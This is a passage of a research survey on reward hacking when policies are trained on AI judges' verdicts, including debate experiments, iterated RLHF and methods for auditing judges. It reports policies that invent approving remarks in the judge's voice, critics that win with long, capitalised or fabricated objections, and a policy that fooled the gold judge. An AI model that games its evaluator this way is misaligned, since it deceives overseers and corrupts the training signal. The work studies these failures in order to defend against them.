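Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the policy exploited the judge at all four. Even the largest weight may have been too weak to test the effect of a strict penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.1 allows the best policy to make an output about 22,000 times more likely, and the rewards in these runs probably covered a wider range. A much stronger penalty would also have prevented more useful learning.

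To stop at the right moment, a developer needs a measure of quality that the policy hasn't learned to exploit. Occasional checks by a trusted judge would have located the peak in quality for policies trained against Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges. Policies trained against their reasoning judges fooled the gold judge itself, so its scores gave no reason to stop. In Zhou's main experiment, accuracy had no peak because it never rose.

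Both remedies can limit the damage from a bias that all available judges share, although they leave it in the reward.

### Fresh verdicts on new outputs

A reward model learns from the outputs of an earlier policy. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the reward model can become unreliable at high rewards, because the early policy rarely produced outputs that good. Developers can collect verdicts on the current policy's outputs, refit the reward model and continue training, but each round takes time and money.

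Gao and colleagues calculated what this might achieve. If the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gold score is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The formula adds up $k$ equal gains. In the earlier example, one reward model gave a peak score of 1.36, so four rounds of the same length would give 5.4. Gao and colleagues expected the assumption of equal gains to fail when $k$ was large.

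*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF in AlpacaFarm, which simulates human feedback. Overoptimization decreased as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but gains diminished over successive rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but restrictive. With other starting points, the policy often failed to recover from overoptimization that occurred in early rounds.

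Fresh verdicts can correct a reward model's systematic errors, which ensembles may miss when all the models learned from the same incomplete data. For example, if a policy has learned to write overly long answers and the judge scores them low, the new verdicts will train the next reward model to penalise them. This works only if the judge can detect the error. In Zhou's experiment, the judge assessed new outputs in every round, and after five rounds its pass rate was still around 0.9 with no clear gain in accuracy. Liu and colleagues' gold judge gave high scores to manipulative outputs, so new labels from it would have rewarded such outputs again.

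### Making the judge answer first

The remedy that worked against a bias shared by several judges was a change in the judge's procedure. Zhou first told the judge to recompute the answer and reject anything uncertain, but it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted 1.2%. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases, so it had apparently been adjusting its calculation to match that answer.

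Zhou then rewarded the policy only when its answer matched an answer the judge had produced without seeing the policy's. Over three training runs, none of the roughly 380 wrong answers that Zhou checked received a reward. The policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat, as in the main experiment, but the reward no longer overestimated it.

This method needs a judge that can solve the problem, and answers that are easy to compare. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the mathematics questions when it was free to reason. On the coding problems, answering first reduced the gap between approval and correctness from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong. A weak debate judge may have the same problem, since developers would use debate mainly for questions the judge can't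 answer alone.

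## Policies trained on debate verdicts

A debate judge doesn't have to solve the problem first, because a critic as capable as the policy looks for flaws. The critic may stop helping the judge during training, since the policy learns to get past the critic while the critic learns to win. Kenton and colleagues ran the fullest test of this so far, on competition mathematics.

### Training with and without a critic

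The policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, played both the proposer, Alice, and the critic, Bob, and reasoned privately before each turn. The fixed judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose eight votes on Alice's final answer set the rewards. Kenton and colleagues compared this setup with training in which the judge saw only Alice's solution, and with training on the reference answers. The two versions with a judge used the reference answers only to measure results.

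The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was fairly capable but weaker than the policy it trained.

To track the judge's errors, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the verdict and the correctness of the answer. If $a$ is the share of answers that are correct and $q$ the share that the judge accepts, it relates to Youden's J as follows:

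$$\text{MCC} = J\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{q(1-q)}}$$

J and the MCC are equal when the judge accepts as many answers as are correct. The MCC is higher when the judge accepts almost every answer. If 70% of answers are correct and the judge accepts 98% of those and 90% of the rest, J is 0.08 but the MCC is 0.18. When the MCC falls, J may therefore have fallen even more steeply.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and accuracy peaked and then declined. Alice learned to write comments approving her own solution in the voice of the judge or Bob. About 90% of outputs did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. She also relied on authoritative language and sometimes declared the problem flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

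In one published transcript, a boss puts nine letters on a pile during the day, and a secretary always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice noted that any of the first seven letters might remain, which gives $2^7 = 128$ sets, but she assumed that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon. The secretary may already have typed letter 9, or the boss may deliver it after some of the remaining letters are done. Each set of $k$ letters remaining from the first seven therefore allows $k+2$ orders, and the total is 704. Alice followed her answer of 128 with invented remarks from Bob, who "can't find flaws", and from an approving judge, and the real judge accepted her answer.

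Invented approval is a more dangerous error than a gap in the tests for one program because it works on any problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy trained on reference answers did much worse on new problems than on those it was trained on. The gap in reward was smaller for the policy trained on the judge's verdicts. They conclude that convincing a judge generalises more easily than mathematics does, so even a small number of exploitable prompts could affect behaviour widely.

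With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% with reference answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's unaided verdicts and training with reference answers.

That percentage is rough because it depends on a single run with reference answers. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, the recovered share would have been 37% or 57%. The two-point advantage over the baseline comes from four debate runs and three baseline runs. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence.

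The difference in peaks probably understates the benefit to a developer. Kenton and colleagues used the reference answers to find each peak. A developer without those answers wouldn't know when to stop training, and would lose much more by training the baseline too long than by training the debaters too long.

Slower training may explain part of the stability. To keep the two roles in balance, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's and used only about half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. Both changes would delay reward hacking even if the critic had no effect. But they do not obviously explain why accuracy stayed level after its peak, and matches between earlier and later versions of the players suggest that the players had stopped learning. Alice improved against a fixed Bob for about the first 40% of training, and Bob improved against a fixed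 Alice for about the first 25%. After those points, neither made consistent progress, and the players did not cycle through strategies.

Some of the late critiques pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or claims she hadn't justified. Others complained about the wording of the problem, for instance that it didn't specify real or complex numbers. These complaints won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority. Bob was instructed in one version of the prompt to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and in another to present the strongest case against Alice. After training, he showed the same adversarial behaviour with both prompts, because the reward outweighed the instructions.

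### When the critic exploits the judge

Those results depended on limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that increased the further a critique went over the limit. Kenton and colleagues report in the accompanying post that, without a limit, long critiques won almost every debate and made accuracy collapse.

The judge's preference for long arguments is a systematic error, and the critic, Bob, was in a better position to exploit it than the proposer, Alice. Bob sees Alice's solution before he writes and can adapt to it, while she has to anticipate every possible attack. If his attacks cut the judge's acceptance rate from 85% to 5% for correct answers and from 30% to 2% for incorrect ones, J (the difference between the two rates) would fall from 0.55 to 0.03. Alice would still win more often when she was right, but the difference would be almost too small to learn from.

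A J close to zero should only stop learning, so it does not fully explain the collapse. One possibility is that the few debates Alice still won depended on something other than a correct answer, such as how well her style withstood Bob's attacks. Training would then have reinforced that style and made her mathematics worse.

A word limit stops the critic from exploiting the judge's bias towards length but does not correct that bias, much as a fixed speaking order protects against a judge who favours the last speaker. The critic then looks for other biases to exploit. Limited to 150 words, Bob turned to bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, though Alice's accuracy remained stable. In their post, Kenton and colleagues describe critiques in capital letters that demanded a verdict against a supposedly catastrophic and irrefutable flaw. A subtle error may also take more than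 150 words to explain, in which case the judge will accept an answer that a fuller critique would have exposed.

Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless some rule restrains them. They worry less about Bob, the critic, lying, because only Alice's first answer matters after training. They compare him to a defence attorney, who must argue the case whatever the truth. The comparison holds as long as the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones after hearing Bob.

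Under that condition, training can still improve the policy despite considerable exploitation of the judge. Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent runs by another team, in which the proposer became more accurate even though the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The proposer, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had already nearly mastered its mathematics problems, so the other team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. In the runs with a weak judge, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions as training went on. When the critic spoke last, it learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it at the end, when the proposer could no longer reply. The team ran each configuration only once, so the size of the accuracy gain is uncertain.

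The two outcomes are compatible when the judge is measured by J instead of accuracy. Suppose the critic's rhetoric halves the judge's acceptance rates, from 90% to 45% for correct answers and from 40% to 20% for incorrect ones. The judge now rejects most correct answers, but J is still positive, at 0.25, so the proposer still gains by being right. Learning would stop if the critic made the two rates equal, and it would reverse if the judge accepted incorrect answers more often than correct ones.

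Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they told Bob to mislead. Facing a weakened judge, he invented arithmetic errors and kept doing so throughout training. The verdicts became less accurate, yet Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as with an ordinary critic. They also told Alice to give wrong answers, but after about a fifth of the training she was ignoring the instruction, presumably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a mild test, since an instruction is easier to override than a goal that a model has learned.

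### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

To test debate with a less capable judge, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than fifty words. They also tried a longer format in which Alice replies to Bob before the judge decides. The table shows the judge's MCC during training.

| Judge | No critic | Critic | Critic and rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Fell steadily | Stayed stable for much longer | No advantage over a critic alone |
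| Weakened | Fell faster | Held up better than with no critic | Held up best, declining about as slowly as the standard judge with a critic |

With the rebuttal, the weakened judge produced a policy nearly as accurate as the one trained by the standard judge with a critic. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level. This fits the theory of noisy rewards, in which a low but stable J slows training, whereas a J that keeps falling can eventually train the policy in the wrong direction.

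With the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed, often by inventing quotations or claiming that Alice had misread the question. Alice's rebuttals used capitals, bold text and accusations. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than it had without the rebuttal. Letting Alice answer false quotations may have been enough to reduce their effect, but Kenton and colleagues do not test that explanation.

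In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice's model fixed and trained Bob, the critic, with the reference answers. Bob learned to classify Alice's answers reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. He could therefore learn to recognise errors that he had trouble conveying to the judge. The judge may have resisted changing its verdict, or its verdicts may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal. In either case, making the critic more capable would not by itself remove the judge's errors from the reward.

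### Why comparing two answers failed

Kenton and colleagues also tried to help the judge without a critic, by showing it two solutions to the same problem. The solution the judge preferred earned a reward of 1, and the other earned 0. The researchers hoped a correct solution would make the flaws in a wrong one easier to see, but the policy exploited this judge faster than it exploited a judge that saw only one solution.

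They attribute the failure to preferences unrelated to correctness. The format gives such preferences a lot of influence because the judge must choose between two solutions even when both are correct or both are wrong. If 70% of solutions are correct and the two are independent, both are correct in 49% of pairs and both are wrong in 9%. A good judge can reward the correct solution in the other 42%, but in the 58% where the solutions are equally correct, any consistent preference for style determines the entire reward. The real share of such pairs was probably higher, because solutions to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. A judge who assesses solutions one at a time can give full reward to two correct ones, or none to two wrong ones.

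The comparison was a preliminary experiment on the full dataset, with no held-out problems. Still, the result is a reason for caution about reward models, which developers often fit to this kind of pairwise verdict. Allowing ties would remove some of the pressure.

In a second attempt, Alice had to present her solution in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the formatting rules took capacity away from the reasoning.

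### Whether the critic has to learn

In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training with a fixed critic did no better than training without one, and sometimes did worse. They conclude that the critic must train alongside the proposer. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, got a different result with a less compute-intensive method that selects among outputs instead of training a model.

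For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 rebuttals of each critique. With rebuttals, this came to more than 52,000 outputs per question, at a cost of about $500. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The researchers could then calculate which solution best-of-n selection would favour, and separately vary how strongly the critic was optimised to win. Because the judge's verdicts select a debater's outputs, this approximates training debaters on verdicts from their own debates.

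The main tests covered 28 questions that the solver usually got wrong. On the programming questions, stronger selection by the judge alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. On visual puzzles, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, and a critic raised it further. A rebuttal helped on both kinds of task but made results worse on formal proofs. On those proofs, giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate.

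Selecting the most damaging critique made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy, perhaps because optimizing the critic can help on some questions and hurt on others. Suppose three critiques of a solution leave the judge 90%, 80% and 10% sure that the solution is correct. The average is 60%, but a critic trying to win would always use the third critique. The lower score is an improvement if that critique exposes a real flaw and a mistake if it invents a flaw in a correct solution, but the judge's probabilities are the same in both cases.

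Arcadia Alignment found both patterns. On five of the ten programming questions, a stronger critic helped because it was better at calculating a counterexample. On another question, no critic could find one, and optimization made the result worse.

One of the published counterexamples is wrong. The program was meant to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching network. In the smallest branching case, the walk starts at a centre joined to two end points. The program's formula gives 6 steps. The critique gave the answer as 4, and the judge's confidence in the program fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes two steps to reach one end point and return to the centre, then three more on average to reach the other. The judge was right to reject the program, but it had accepted a false calculation. A similar error could lead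 it to reject a correct program.

A follow-up comment on the post attributes most of the benefit to averaging. The unoptimized critic's score averages the results of 50 critiques, which removes much of the random error in the judge's response to any one critique. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, each solution received only one critique, so the eight votes averaged out only the judge's own variation.

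This may also explain part of the disagreement about fixed critics. Another likely reason is that selection cannot transfer a trick from one question to the next. Alice's impersonation of the judge spread because training reinforced it on thousands of problems, and a fixed critic could not adapt to it. Arcadia Alignment notes this limitation and adds that the proposer may not have faced enough pressure to defeat the critic. The evidence so far favours a learning critic in long training runs, although the result with fixed critics comes from preliminary experiments.

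### Frozen and retrained judges

In all these experiments the judge stayed fixed while the players adapted. A small image experiment from 2026, modelled on Irving and colleagues' digit experiment, compared fixed judges with judges that kept learning. The judge saw 4 of the 36 cells in an image, and search procedures chose which cells to reveal and which answer to defend.

When the judge was trained only on random cells, a single player's answers became less accurate as its search grew stronger, by 3 to 23 points across six datasets. Under debate, accuracy stayed roughly the same. But debate never beat averaging the judge's opinion over random cells by more than 3 points. Debate also lost its advantage over a single player when the judge continued to train on the evidence each format produced. On handwritten digits, the single player was right 94.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for the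 best debate format.

In this experiment, debate mainly kept the players away from the judge's blind spots, and it helped little when the judge didn't have those blind spots. The same could be true of the mathematics results, since Kenton and colleagues never updated their judge. The images may also be a poor test of argument, because the players could reveal evidence but not explain it. Retraining a judge also requires true labels, which developers lack on the questions where they would most want debate.

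### Earlier training with assigned sides

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) showed the first clear gain from training models to debate. Radhakrishnan had tried this in 2023 and found no significant improvement. Arnesen and colleagues used the reading task in which the debaters can see a story and the judge cannot. Each debater had to defend an assigned answer, right or wrong.

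Their judge was in effect a reward model for debates. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from two earlier studies to read a whole debate and give the probability that each side was right. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo was shown one-sided arguments, half of them for a wrong answer, and agreed with 72%. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer speeches that made the judge more confident in the speaker's side. For this they used a modified form of direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on pairs of outputs without the usual reinforcement learning loop.

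The trained debater won 67% of debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before this stage of training. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the training did not reward the debaters for accurate verdicts. Consultants trained to argue without an opponent also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

Debate training nearly doubled the number of words that debaters quoted from the story. Consultancy training reduced quoting by 70%, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in the consultants' second speech had already appeared in their first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had played no part in training. Its preferences had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's for debaters, but only 0.51 for consultants. This is what one would expect if the consultants had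 learned the quirks of one judge while the debaters had learned to present evidence.

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from hearing both sides, and surprisingly little came from rebuttal. Averaged over the stages of training, judges were right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% with two consultants read side by side who had not seen each other's arguments, and 77% with a debate.

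This experiment can't show whether judge errors reach a policy's answers, because the debaters defended assigned answers. A model that has learned to do this well might still choose the wrong answer itself. Kenton and colleagues address this by letting Alice choose which answer to defend and measuring whether her choice is correct.

### An attempt at prover–estimator training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in the prover–estimator format, in which Bob estimates the probability of each of Alice's supporting claims. They used the same reading task, but a stronger language model checked the final claims in place of the human. They conclude that the players exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative strategies, and that the incentives in debate theory do not carry over to this kind of training.

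Their measurements support the weaker conclusion that almost nothing was learned. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, and its average reward stayed near or below zero. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no upward trend. The prover received an update only once every five iterations, or about 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations. In a sample debate from a larger model, the supporting claims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimates stayed near 50%.

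A player can't exploit an error that it never learns to trigger, so this experiment provides little evidence about how judge errors spread. It does show a practical obstacle to applying the theory, which requires Alice to break an argument into relevant claims and Bob to estimate their probability. These small models could do neither. Guan and Hou describe the failure as structural, but they also list small models, short debates and unreliable labels among their limitations, so better models might remove the problem.

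### From debaters to a separate policy

The training runs described so far all reward the debaters. Arnesen and colleagues also train a model to predict human verdicts, but they use its predictions to train a debater. None of these studies fits a reward model to debate verdicts and then uses it to train a separate policy that only answers questions.

Lang, Huang and Li's *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) comes closer to having a separate student. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from labels supplied by a weaker supervisor. Kenton and colleagues' own judge never changes, but they explain that Lang and colleagues fine-tune the weak supervisor on data generated by strong debaters, so debate improves the supervisor before it labels anything. If the supervisor learned to accept a false argument, the error could affect every label it later gave, including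 labels on questions that nobody had debated.

The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues is another partial case, because its reward model learned from verdicts on arguments written for debate research. The policy trained with that reward model argued without an opponent and still learned to mislead people.

Some of the results above should carry over to a separate policy. If the judge and critic both miss an error, the labels will reward it, whichever policy is trained on them. If a critic lowers the judge's false positive rate, the labels will contain fewer false positives. A reward model can also learn a judge's preference from a modest number of examples when that preference generalises across questions, as the judge's trust in invented approval did.

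A reward model trained on debate verdicts may lack the critic's ability to respond to new tricks. Suppose the critic exposes a certain kind of bad argument in 90% of the collected debates. The reward model will then give such arguments a low score. If the policy later produces a variant that looks different, the reward model may score it like an ordinary good answer, because the data contains no debates about it. A critic that took part in training would read the new variant and might find the flaw. Kenton and colleagues got poor results with fixed critics, which is a bad sign because a fitted reward model that sees only the answer is even more limited. New debates about the policy's latest outputs would restore some of the protection.

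The critic's exploits might do less damage in this arrangement. If long critiques defeat every answer equally often, a reward model that scores answers will lower all their scores by the same amount, which cancels out when comparing answers to the same question. It would take more verdicts to find the small differences that remain. But if the exploits work better against some correct answers than others, the reward model will penalise whatever the more vulnerable answers have in common. For example, if a critic wins by complaining about ambiguous wording, a separate policy could learn to avoid cautious or qualified answers, even after the developer has discarded the critic.

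## How accurate the judge must be

No single accuracy threshold determines whether a judge can be used to train a good policy. A more accurate judge may provide a weaker reward signal than a less accurate one, and a few exploitable errors can do more harm than many random ones. A developer can still set requirements for the judge and check most of them before and during training.

### Why accuracy misleads

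Suppose 80% of a policy's outputs are correct. A lenient judge accepts 95% of the correct outputs and 60% of the incorrect ones, while a strict judge accepts 80% and 10%. The table shows both judges' accuracy on these outputs and on a second set in which half are correct.

| Judge | Youden's J | Accuracy, 80% correct | Accuracy, 50% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.35 | 84% | 67.5% |
| Strict | 0.70 | 82% | 85% |

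The lenient judge is slightly more accurate than the strict judge on the first set and far less accurate on the second, although it applies the same standards to both. It is the more accurate judge whenever more than 77% of the outputs are correct. J doesn't depend on the share of outputs that are correct. The strict judge's J is twice as high, so a reward model needs only about a quarter as many verdicts from it as from the lenient judge.

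A fixed judge's accuracy can also change during training as the policy's outputs change. If the policy improves until 95% of its outputs are correct, the lenient judge's accuracy rises to 92% and the strict judge's falls to 80.5%.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging a judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect outputs, which gives (J + 1)/2. The last column shows this figure for the two judges above. They also show that the difference between a judge's acceptance rates for two models is J times the difference between the models' true shares of correct outputs. If the policy's share of correct outputs rose by 10 points, the lenient judge's acceptance rate would therefore rise by 3.5 points and the strict judge's by 7.

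In one of their cases, two judges checked 1,000 outputs, 8.3% of which were safety violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the other outputs. The second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge was more accurate, at 90% compared with 85%, but the first had the higher J, at 0.61 compared with 0.49.

Macro-F1 also ranked the wrong judge higher in that case, because it too changes with the share of correct answers. It is safer for comparing two procedures on the same answers, as Elasky and colleagues did, than for comparing judges across tasks.

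### Three requirements

Verdicts can train a good policy if they meet these conditions:

1. The judge does better than chance on every kind of comparison that matters.
2. The developer has enough verdicts or training steps for the amount of noise.
3. The policy cannot reach any class of wrong outputs that earns more reward than correct ones.

A judge must do better than chance separately on each subject, level of difficulty and type of mistake. That means a J above zero or, when the judge compares two outputs, choosing the better one more than half the time. An average can hide failures, as Xin (2026) shows in *Where the Verifier Fails*. One mathematics checker treated numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01%. It accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers Xin gave it, and these were all the cases where the right answer was 10,000 or more. Training a policy with this checker on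 counting problems with answers that large would not discourage off-by-one errors.

Distinguishing a J of 0.2 from zero in one group, with a margin of two standard errors, takes about 50 correct and 50 incorrect outputs. For a J of 0.1, it takes about 200 of each. Checking every combination of 20 subjects and three difficulty levels would take about 6,000 debates with known answers, even for a J of 0.2.

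Noise is the simplest problem to solve, because a developer can collect more data. If errors are random, a judge with a J of 0.35 needs about eight times as many verdicts as an error-free judge, and one with a J of 0.70 needs about twice as many. Repeating each verdict also helps. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge of phone-app agents that could give different verdicts on the same recorded attempt. The developers had it judge each attempt five times and check a list of specific conditions instead of giving one overall opinion. The success rate rose from 72.52% to 77.42%, which they attribute to measuring the same objective more accurately. However, the old rules had let an attempt pass if it met any one condition, so some of the gain may have come from removing systematic false positives.

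### The worst outputs the policy can reach

More data does not help when the judge prefers some kind of wrong output to a correct one. The judge's accuracy barely reflects this problem when such outputs are rare, because accuracy is an average over the outputs the policy currently produces. If one in 10,000 outputs is of this kind, they can change the judge's accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, and a test on 2,000 outputs would probably include none of them. Training changes how often the policy produces each kind of output, so the average can change too, as the 1% trigger example showed.

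Gupta and Joshi cite a related theoretical result from *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026). When a developer samples many outputs and selects among them with an imperfect checker, the achievable accuracy depends on how the checker behaves when it is strict enough to make almost no false positives. Measurements with only a few samples can't predict that accuracy.

Limiting optimization relaxes the requirement, because wrong outputs that earn more than correct ones stay rare if they start rare enough. Suppose again that 60% of a policy's outputs are correct and the judge accepts 90% of those. The reward is the acceptance rate, so a wrong output can earn at most 0.1 more than a correct one. Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the ratio of these higher-earning wrong outputs to correct ones by at most $e^{0.1/\beta}$. The table shows how rare they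 must be at the start to stay below one per 100 correct outputs.

| $\beta$ | Largest safe starting share | Outputs to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 450 | 1,400 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 1,200 | 3,700 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 25,000 | 74,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 3.7 million | 11 million |

The share combines every kind of wrong output that the judge prefers to a correct one. The last column gives the number of randomly chosen outputs a developer would have to check, without finding any such outputs, to be 95% confident that the share is small enough. A team of people could check that many when the penalty is strong, but the number is unrealistically large when the penalty is weak.

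These figures are too optimistic in some cases. The formula applies to each question separately, so outputs that are rare overall could still take over on a few questions where they are common. Training can also spread a habit from one kind of output to related ones faster than the formula predicts. And if the reward is a reward model's raw score, the lead over correct outputs may be much larger than 0.1.

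### The 81% and 92% thresholds

Gupta and Joshi summarise one experiment as showing that judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report the experiment in *VerifyBench*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with five different checkers as judges. They had measured each checker's accuracy on a balanced set of 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect answers, and on a harder set of 1,000 answers on which five strong models had disagreed. The values of J below are calculated from accuracy on the balanced set.

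| Checker | Accuracy, balanced set | J | Accuracy, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.95% | 0.22 | 33.9% |
| math-verify (a program) | 66.95% | 0.34 | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.10% | 0.62 | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.00% | 0.84 | 72.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.80% | 0.90 | 84.3% |

The two figures are the accuracies of two checkers. Yan and colleagues trained with no checker whose accuracy fell between them, so they did not measure a threshold. They also used only one policy in these reinforcement learning runs.

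The failures don't fit the theory of random errors either. If errors are random, a J of 0.62 should slow training without reversing it. Rad and colleagues trained a policy on randomly corrupted rewards, and it improved even at a J of 0.3. The weaker checkers' errors must therefore have been systematic, or their J must have been much lower on the policy's own outputs than on the test set. Yan and colleagues blame substantial bias in the rewards and list reward hacking among the issues their work leaves open.

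Unlike a debate judge, the checkers could also see the reference answer and only had to compare it with the policy's. When Yan and colleagues removed the reference answer, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.00% to 74.40%. None of the 12 models in that test, which date from 2024 and 2025, exceeded 80.15%. The experiment never used judges without a reference answer to train a policy, so it doesn't show whether 81% is a general minimum that would rule out all 12 models.

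Other results show that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set can matter little to the policy trained with it. *xVerify* (2025) introduced a family of models trained to check answers, and even the smallest outperformed every other method tested except GPT-4o. On Yan and colleagues' balanced set, the 8-billion-parameter version scores 91.95%, 25 points above math-verify. But Gupta and Joshi report that replacing math-verify with xVerify as the training reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. They also cite a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but produced better policies.

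The mix of questions may be part of the explanation, since math-verify correctly grades 85.6% of numerical answers but only 51.6% of answers in words. If a training set consists mainly of problems with numerical answers, math-verify's low overall score poorly predicts the rewards it will give, and a better checker has fewer of its errors to correct. A developer should therefore measure a debate judge on the questions and outputs it will face in training instead of relying on a general benchmark.

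### How far the judge can overstate accuracy

Zhou gives a limit that doesn't require any assumption about the kind of error. If $a$ is the policy's true accuracy, $f$ the judge's false positive rate and $m$ its false negative rate, the judge's pass rate exceeds the true accuracy by

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - am \le 1-a$$

The gap between a policy's apparent and actual accuracy is largest when the judge accepts everything. A policy that is right 20% of the time can then look 80 points better than it is, while one that is right 90% of the time can look only 10 points better. In Zhou's main experiment, accuracy started at 20.9%, which allowed a gap of 79.1 points, and self-play produced a gap of 73.5 points. When the policy could reason step by step, its accuracy was 83.6%, and the gap was 8.6 points out of a possible 16.4.

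This is a problem for debate, since developers would most want to use it on questions that the policy often gets wrong. The limit also protects an accurate policy less than it seems to. It always holds for the policy's current accuracy, but Zhou uses the starting accuracy as a forecast, which assumes that training doesn't make the policy worse. In the 1% trigger example, accuracy started at 60%, so the forecast would have limited the gap to 0.40, but accuracy collapsed during training and the gap ended close to 1.

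Zhou also proposes a warning score that a developer can calculate before training. The score is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of wrong answers, which equals the share of all outputs that are wrong but that the judge accepts. The score correctly ranked Zhou's settings by how severe the reward hacking became. It would not detect a rare trigger, though, because an exploit found in 1% of outputs adds only 0.01 to the score.

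### How to audit a judge

An audit can start by checking the debate itself, before anyone trains a policy. Elasky and colleagues suggest looking for the two conditions that accompanied debate's gains in their tests: the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge verifies what the critic says. They consider this rule a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

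Zhou's work provides a test of whether a judge that claims to solve the problem independently does so. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it can accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. The judge that Zhou told to recompute answers failed this test, with a false positive rate of 72% and an error rate of only 7%. The same test could reveal a debate judge that copies the critic's or proposer's answer.

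The next step is to repeat verdicts on the same debate. Suppose a judge gives nine verdicts on each of 300 debates with known answers, and single verdicts are wrong 25% of the time while majority verdicts are wrong 20% of the time. Voting has removed five points of random error, and most of the other 20 points are errors that the judge repeats. More votes would then waste money. Holding the debate again with new arguments is also worthwhile, because if the verdict changes only then, the variation comes from the debaters, and repeated votes on one transcript would never average it out.

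Separating bias from noise in this way requires some known answers, and Xin shows how to create many of them for mathematics without human labelling. Rewriting a correct answer without changing its meaning produces another correct answer, so a checker that rejects it has made a false negative. Changing the answer's value makes it wrong, so a checker that accepts it has made a false positive. Xin collected 307,420 verdicts this way. Four versions of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers, and most of one version's failures came from spaces and punctuation.

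A developer could similarly plant errors in correct solutions and let the debaters argue over them. Planted errors may be easier or harder to detect than the policy's own, so the sample should also include real outputs. Xin recommends counting failures to return a verdict separately from rejections. One checker failed to return a verdict on 12.7% of equivalent answers but judged all the others correctly. If a developer counts every unfinished verdict in a debate as a rejection, a limit on the judge's output could look like a bias against long arguments.

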